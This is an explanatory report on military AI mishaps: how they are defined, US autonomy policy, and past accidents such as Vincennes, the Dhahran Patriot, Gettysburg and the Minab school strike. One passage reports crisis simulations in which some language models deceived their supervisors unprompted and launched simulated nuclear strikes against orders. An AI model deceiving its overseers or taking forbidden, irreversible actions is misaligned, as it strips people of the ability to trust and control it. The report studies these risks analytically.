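# Military AI mishaps: how they could happen and how they could be investigated

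## What counts as a military AI mishap, and which systems are in question?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer weapons and help plan operations, and a failure in any of these tasks can kill people nobody meant to harm. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of armed drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones search for them one by one. They destroy several tanks. They also destroy a bulldozer, with its driver inside, because their software classifies it as a tank.

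The example of the scattered tanks comes from Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the bulldozer is an addition. Such an accident is a mishap, meaning an unintended event in which a military system causes death, injury or serious damage. It is an AI mishap if an AI system's output or behaviour was among the causes.

### Mishaps, attacks, misuse and accepted harm

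The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) drew a similar line in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which separates failures from accidents. A failure is any loss of intended function, harmful or not. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or does harm at an unintended time or place. If a drone loses its way and crashes, the crash is a failure even in an empty field, and it is also an accident if the drone hits a house. The definition of a mishap is slightly wider than UNIDIR's definition of an accident because it also covers serious damage to property. Mishaps include friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

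An enemy attack is not a mishap for the side that suffers it. Events are harder to classify when an enemy interferes with a weapon. UNIDIR lists jamming, decoys, hacking and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor or receiver) among the causes of failure. If spoofing sends a missile into a hospital, the side that fired it has had a mishap with a hostile cause, because it launched the weapon and did not intend the result, but if hackers take over the missile and choose the hospital as its target, the event is an attack.

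Deliberate misuse also falls outside the definition. If an officer designates a village as a target to punish its inhabitants, the harm is intended, however much he relied on software.

Civilian harm that a commander foresaw and accepted is not a mishap, whether the attack was lawful or criminal. The law of war permits an attack that will probably kill civilians, provided that the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If a commander approves an attack that software estimates will kill five civilians, and five die, there has been no accident. But if the software missed people on an upper floor and forty die, the event is a mishap, because the other thirty-five deaths were unintended.

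An AI mishap can occur even when the software makes no error. For example, image-recognition software could mark a lorry as a possible rocket launcher and give the match a score of 55 percent, which is a fair estimate. If a tired analyst reads the mark as a confirmation and a strike kills the driver, the event is an AI mishap because the software's output contributed to the strike, though a definition limited to wrong outputs would exclude it. UNIDIR likewise counts breakdowns between people and machines among the causes of failure.

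The other case involves a targeting database, the official record of sites from which planners draw strike targets. An entry lists a building as a barracks, although a clinic moved in years ago. Software retrieves the entry, matches it correctly to the building in a satellite image and proposes a strike. Officers approve the strike, and it kills patients. This is plainly a mishap, but whether it is an *AI* mishap depends on whether the software made a difference. If a clerk with a paper list would have proposed the same building, and the same officers would have approved it, AI made no difference. If the software proposed targets so fast that nobody rechecked the record, or if officers took its proposal as a sign that somebody had checked, it was one of the causes. Outsiders seldom know enough about how the planners worked to apply this test. AI's part in the American strike on a school at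 Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is still in dispute.

### Systems of intermediate capability

An intermediate-capability system is an AI system good enough for armed forces to trust it with consequential military tasks, but unable to pursue its own aims against its operators' resistance. This is a working definition with no standing in law or military doctrine, and its boundaries are rough. It excludes software that sorts spare parts or drafts routine letters, as well as a system, so far hypothetical in military service, that would carry on with its own plan while its operators tried to stop it. A drone that has lost its radio link still qualifies because, although nobody can recall it, it is carrying out its instructions and has no conflicting aims. The category matters partly because an accident at this level might serve as a warning shot, a harmful but limited AI failure that reveals a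 larger danger in time to act on it.

### Who decides what

The US Defense Department classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same while a person watches and can intervene. Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve the attack, or "on the loop", who can stop it. As Just Security explains, the label depends on both what the weapon can do and how a military chooses to operate it.

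Armed forces automated air defence early because a crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The American Patriot missile system, which is in service, has an automatic mode in which the software launches interceptors at radar objects it classifies as threats unless the crew stops it. In its semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each launch. People decide where to place the battery, which mode to use and what rules the software uses to classify objects.

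People keep varying degrees of control over drones and vessels that steer themselves or select targets. In February 2025, Russia fielded the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then crashes into its target). Just Security reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that the V2U can find, choose and attack a target without an operator, which would leave people to decide only when and where to launch it. Ukrainian operators kept more control in Operation Spiderweb, their June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. They picked the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software could rank the targets in view and keep the drones on course if the signal dropped. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, could apparently carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.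 An American project is reportedly still developing autonomous armed jet skis.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and proposes targets or plans, while people decide whether to act on them. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting and intelligence platform, built by the software company Palantir. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes contractors' products that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains" to soldiers. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story published by NDTV. Even if that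 is accurate, it may understate the software's influence, because the software determines what is displayed, how it is labelled and what is listed first, and an officer cannot weigh a warning sign that the display leaves out.

Language-model agents are the newest of these systems. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. An agent is a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Scale AI, an American company, calls the military use of agents to plan, test and execute such steps "agentic warfare". A person sets the task and, in planning work, approves the plan, but the agent decides the steps in between, including which records to search and which options to compare or drop. In a cyber operation, some of those steps may act directly on a live network, so a person who approves the task may be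 approving actions they have not seen. The clearest public example is a network of agents for battle management and targeting that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced in June 2026. He described it as something the Pentagon was building, so the evidence of fielding is weaker than for Patriot or Maven.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It mainly requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

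Developers must also test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily and switch off its functions. This last rule is directly relevant to the misread 55 percent score.

Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change enough to fall outside the original approval, it must go through both reviews again.

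The exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. The same exemption covers operator-supervised systems that aim at equipment and defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attack, so much automated air defence would go through ordinary procurement rules. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities or to any system that is not a weapon, which on a plain reading leaves out decision-support software and planning agents. UNIDIR anticipated this problem in 2016, warning that definitions based on what a weapon does after launch might prove too narrow once software became closely involved in choosing targets beforehand. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

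The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points about the 2012 version, and they are still true of the 2023 version, which allows such weapons after review.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), so the update was due about 3 September. Press coverage up to 2 December contains no report that the Pentagon has issued it. This is weak evidence that no update exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, and Bloomberg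 first reported the change in June.

### How far such systems are in use in late 2026

Weapons with some AI assistance are in use in several wars. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a November 2026 newsletter digest from Banner and Backbone, cites Reuters for their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It also cites the American broadcaster NPR for the claim that people still remotely control those used in Ukraine and Gaza. That claim seems to conflict with the Ukrainian account of the V2U, unless the V2U is rare or operators usually control it more closely than it requires. Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate Reuters gives in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that estimate covers all types of drones and does not measure autonomy.

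Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and found no reports to the contrary. The Pentagon has not commented directly on this.

The best public view of coming military AI systems is a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, published on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of these projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in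 use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so these numbers do not give a failure rate, but they suggest that monitoring, which investigators would depend on after an accident, is not yet routine.

The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous and counter-drone weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread robotic weapons across the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of initial operation by 1 October 2027, though a new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress. Two days before the announcement, Hegseth had signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one service may no longer repeat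 another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and officials will grant interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk. Fewer repeat reviews mean fewer chances to catch a fault that the first review missed, though there is a reasonable case for the change, since a base without defences against drones is also in danger.

According to the revised targeting doctrine, current practice keeps a human in the loop, but there will be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

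### The upper boundary is moving

Military software now contains more than one type of AI. An image classifier, the older type, only learns to label pictures, for example as "tank" or "lorry", so its worst error is a wrong label. A general language model in the same software can summarise intelligence, write code, compare plans and, as an agent, act on its own conclusions. Fujimoto and Benz expect partnerships between arms contractors and leading AI companies to put such models into existing military tools. White House policy also supports wider use. NSPM-11 calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", and for closing the gap between the models the public can use and those available to staff. The most capable AI in military software is therefore likely to change whenever an AI company releases a stronger model.

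There is some evidence from simulations of how such models behave near the upper boundary. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments from 2025 in which 12 language models played out crises. Some of the models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning ability did not remove the problem. Making a forbidden move in a simulation does not show that a model could resist operators who can cut the power, and companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones. The results therefore do not show that any system now in service is above the boundary, or that its successor will stay below it. NSPM-11 ordered defence and intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, which would be early October 2026, with publication only "where appropriate".

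## How have automated weapons failed before?

Warships and missile batteries used software to classify aircraft and recommend shots decades before armed forces began adopting language models. Five of the six cases described here led to an official inquiry or audit. For the sixth, a pair of drone-boat accidents in 2025, the only public evidence is press reporting and a book.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

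On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps classify them and matches weapons to targets. Radar operators mistook an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for an F-14 fighter. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

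The official inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied correct data. Its altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy and Congress attributed the error mainly to the effects of stress on the crew, and in particular to "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew that expects an attack misreads the evidence to fit that expectation.

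*Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of software in military accidents, describes two ways the equipment may have contributed. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to work that out from successive readings in the middle of a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change display in the 1970s. Aegis may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about track 4474 would have received the altitude of a plane that was actually descending. Navy captain Kristen Dotterway assembled the evidence for this account, which remains unproven.

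Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability.

### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the air base never fired. This was a failed defence rather than a mishap in the strict sense, because an enemy weapon caused the deaths, but its cause is unusually well documented. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

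When the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The system then processed only the radar returns from an area around that predicted position, called the range gate. If it found the object there, it confirmed the object as a Scud and kept tracking it.

The clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, and its registers (temporary stores for numbers) held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time came out slightly short. GAO gives the accumulated error, and division gives the error in each tenth of a second. Over 100 hours the clock counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, and the converted time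 was 0.3433 seconds short:

0.3433 ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds per tenth of a second

This is less than a ten-millionth of a second, but it grew in proportion to running time, and the range gate moved with it.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
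| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The gate's shift equals the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, although its text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The conclusion is the same at either speed. Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. GAO calculates that this would happen after about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100.

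The Patriot's designers had expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but nobody used the data to work out how long a battery could run before it could no longer track a Scud. On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it didn't say how long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Israelis had noticed the problem because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had decided against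 recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down.

### Patriot friendly fire in Iraq, 2003

Twelve years later, the Patriot failed by firing at the wrong targets. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through another battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and they fired, killing both airmen.

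Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. There were no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By Ding's count, these three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that British investigators blamed the Tornado's loss on a combination of causes, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the missing identification signal. In the F/A-18's case, the system recommended firing at a ballistic missile that did not exist. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such a false track. The operator approved the recommendation "without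 independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a later study by the Center for Naval Analyses. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The Army had deployed the batteries to face heavy missile attack, but in the first 30 days there were only nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have had to counter, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights. With so few real targets, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. A classifier that mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile (a rate invented for illustration) would raise 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. Testers had already found one of the actual faults, that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles,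 but nobody corrected it or covered it in crew training. Exercises had exposed another, the poor performance of its identification equipment, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

The Army later required crews to use manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, so that a person decides whether to fire. According to Brookings, crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles about 17 years after the Tornado's loss. The software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the new rule might not have saved it.

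### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

People suspected a software fault almost at once. The Mail & Guardian published an account of a "computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells. ITWeb, a technology news site, reported that the defence force was investigating a software glitch, and quoted Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, who could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. Young said he had seen such a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s, and that South Africa had automated the guns without help from Oerlikon, the manufacturer,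 which had warned against fully automatic control. A week after the accident, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch in its subheading.

Some evidence against this theory already existed. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the defence minister, Lekota (2007), told parliament that crews had set the guns to manual that day. In manual mode, crews aim the gun and clamp the barrel in position. Computerised limits on the barrel's movement apply only in electric mode. He said the burst was 15 to 20 shots, not hundreds.

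In January 2008 Lekota announced that a board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side had broken. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Engineers advising it also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also blamed a mechanical error, and the official findings ruled out both software and human negligence (Engelbrecht 2008, *Software acquitted*). Young did not accept the finding on negligence or the idea that one broken part was enough to cause the accident. He said the gun seemed to lack its end-stops, which prevent it from turning outside a permitted arc.

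The board had completed its report by mid-January 2008 but did not make it public, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). An opposition party was still asking for it later, in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. Outsiders therefore know the conclusion but not the full engineering evidence. The sheared pins in ten guns still strongly support a mechanical cause, while the case for a software cause rested on how such guns had behaved in trials a decade earlier.

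### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile missed another F/A-18 by about 100 feet, and the ship had targeted a third jet without firing. Gettysburg had the latest version of the Aegis combat system, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

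The carrier's aircraft had struck Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours. As the jets returned, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information centre was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and a radar aircraft overhead had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists these problems along with a malfunction in the ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which queries aircraft by radio and recognises friendly ones by their coded replies.

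Identification friend or foe (IFF) had failed, so the jets appeared as "unknown". The watch team did not know about the failure and thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. They took the jets for cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

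Navy investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the carrier's group. The Navy had also cut a joint exercise from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention software.

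Navy officers told reporters more on the day of publication, saying that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident to correct deficiencies in Aegis, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025. It redacted many of the investigators' conclusions, including any about further discipline, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to the software.

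### Drone boats off California, 2025

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed boats made by BlackSea Technologies out to a US Navy test off California. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was switched off, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Someone sent a command by mistake, and one drone accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, apparently unhurt.

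In another test some weeks later, a drone boat made by Saronic stopped unexpectedly. While operators tried to diagnose a software problem, a BlackSea boat struck it at high speed and rode over its foredeck, as The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* describes.

The Navy and both companies declined to comment. The only public explanation comes from one unnamed person, quoted in a Reuters story that Taiwan News carried, who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, counts the boats as AI systems because they navigate and make decisions autonomously, but it adds no evidence about the cause.

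### Three explanations of such accidents

Scholars have usually explained military accidents with one of two theories. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in the 1980s, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled system each event sets off the next too fast for people to intervene. Better management cannot remove the danger, because tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the problem.

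High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters studied organisations with good safety records, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, and concluded that certain habits prevent accidents even with hazardous technology. These organisations defer to experienced operators, whatever their rank, and learn from small failures.

Ding objects that both theories focus on what happens after a weapon enters service. Military software is usually developed by a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. The people who will use it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements for Aegis and came back for one meeting of a few hours. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, leaves designers unaware of how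 crews will use the system, and makes known faults too costly to fix. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

The Patriot losses of 2003 are Ding's best case. Testers had found the misclassification problem and exercises had exposed the weak identification equipment, yet both faults were still present when the war began. Army researchers set out to study the alertness of Patriot crews but ended up stressing design decisions made years earlier. But Ding concedes that the false missile track behind the F/A-18's loss fits normal accident theory well, because it arose from an interaction between radars that was hard to foresee. The acquisition process also can't explain why a battery went into action without its communications equipment.

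Ding also uses Dhahran, but he overstates his case when he argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the failure, which he attributes to the distance between Army users and the contractor's programmers. The Army had the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. From the 20 percent shift after eight hours, it could have calculated a limit of 20 hours by simple proportion, and if it had sent the crew that number, they would have known to restart the system. High-reliability theory is about this kind of learning from small failures. GAO also found that the Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so it could revise the program quickly once it knew of a problem, although wartime transport delayed the correction needed at Dhahran.

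The Vincennes evidence is mixed. The four minutes available and the possible switch of track numbers support normal accident theory. The crew had little experience of Aegis in combat, and a tactical officer reportedly covered his screen with sticky notes, which supports high-reliability theory. The missing display supports Ding's account, as does a GAO report that criticised Aegis tests in which crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the coming threat. The report appeared three weeks after the shootdown but drew on earlier interviews, so hindsight had little influence on it. Ding also notes that the official inquiry's 153 pages refer to the captain more than 70 times and never to RCA, the contractor. This is good evidence that the investigators neglected RCA, but it does not show how much RCA's decisions contributed to the shootdown.

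High-reliability theory explains more of the Gettysburg shootdown than normal accident theory does, because the crew had lived with failures of the Link 16 data link and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system for weeks, and neither the ship nor the strike group dealt with the warnings. Normal accident theory does fit the number of simultaneous faults. Ding's theory would account for the faulty software, but not for why Gettysburg fired when other ships with the same fault did not.

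If the inquiry was right that software played no part in the Lohatla accident, Ding's theory doesn't cover it. The failure to pass on news of a broken pin in another country is closer to what high-reliability theory warns about, though it also resembles the poor communication between makers and users that Ding describes. Too little is known about the drone boats to favour any of the three theories. Ding recommends early trials with users, and the boat accidents happened in trials, where it is better to discover a fault than in a war. But Manson describes growing pressure to meet a deadline for delivering thousands of drones, and people may learn less from a rushed trial.

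Ding's choice of cases is a more general weakness in his argument. The waterfall process was the usual one, so it also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. Showing that it raises the risk would require comparing accident rates between weapons developed in different ways. Ding's one contrasting case is the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it with constant feedback from users, and when the surge in flights overloaded the program, the unit fixed it within 12 hours. That is encouraging, but it was a single operation with planning software, and Ding warns that the same approach may not suit nuclear command systems. His argument is most convincing as an explanation of why a dangerous fault existed, but whether the fault kills anyone also depends on the crew, their commanders and the circumstances.

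### How far the lessons carry over to machine learning

In machine learning, a program learns rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In public accounts of the first five cases, machine learning played no part in the accidents. Aegis and the Patriot of 1991 and 2003 followed written rules, and Navy officers' statements about Gettysburg concern faults in software code. The drone boats may have used machine learning to navigate, but no public evidence connects it to either accident.

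The older cases are still good evidence of how people behave around a weapon. A crew with one minute to decide will probably accept a wrong label, whether it came from a written rule or a trained model. Users will also run a system in conditions its designers did not expect, as at Dhahran, where they left a Patriot battery on for four days.

But these cases can't be used to estimate how often a trained classifier will make mistakes, or to predict which images or signals will cause them. They may also make diagnosis look easier than it will be. GAO's auditors could examine the Patriot's machine instructions, find the ones that caused the error and check the Army's correction by redoing the arithmetic. A trained model's behaviour usually depends on a very large number of learned values in combination, so there may be no single faulty instruction to find.

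## What part did AI play in the American strikes at Barisha and Minab?

Two American strikes resemble a mishap with a trained model more closely than the older accidents do. In 2019, a trained model reportedly spotted a vehicle at Barisha, Syria, that helicopters then attacked. In 2026, the United States hit a school in Minab, Iran, because an intelligence record was out of date, and it is disputed whether military staff had trusted AI to catch such errors.

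### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing both friends and tearing off Barakat's right arm.

AI's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the story for Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties. Project Maven was the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. By 2019 it had given American forces in Iraq and Syria computer vision, software that recognises objects in images and video. Most American surveillance that night covered the compound itself. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching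 had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

If this account is right, the strike might well not have happened without the software. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the commander apparently then judged that the people inside were a threat. It is unclear what the commander saw on the screen, or whether the software labelled the vehicle as anything more than a vehicle. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, Barisha was an AI mishap in which the software may have made no error. The US military rejected his claim. After the broadcaster NPR investigated the strike, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

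### The comparison with Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven made targeting safer or more dangerous overall, so Shabibi also looked at Somalia. According to Manson, Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase that American special forces used. By then, the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes against al-Shabaab and other insurgents for more than a decade, so one can compare the periods before and after Maven arrived.

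The Intercept's version of Shabibi (2026) makes two claims of different strength. The first is its title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The second is that no evidence supports the view of AI's advocates that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The more modest claim is much easier to defend. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and looser rules could raise civilian deaths with or without AI. More strikes would also raise the death toll, even if each were as accurate as before. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan, so results there may not apply to other wars.

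A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not. Outsiders can't run this test because the military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven. The reported rise is a reason to doubt that AI made American strikes more precise, but weak evidence that it made them less precise.

### How a school in Minab became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Anyone who rechecked the site shortly before the war could have found plenty of evidence that the building was now a school. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders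 ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Just Security adds that the school had bright paint and playgrounds. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people playing in the yard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting. The school also had a website, and Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of it.

In 2019, one American analyst who was examining possible future targets noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official targeting database, and the remarks never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The analyst reportedly also told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times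 over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

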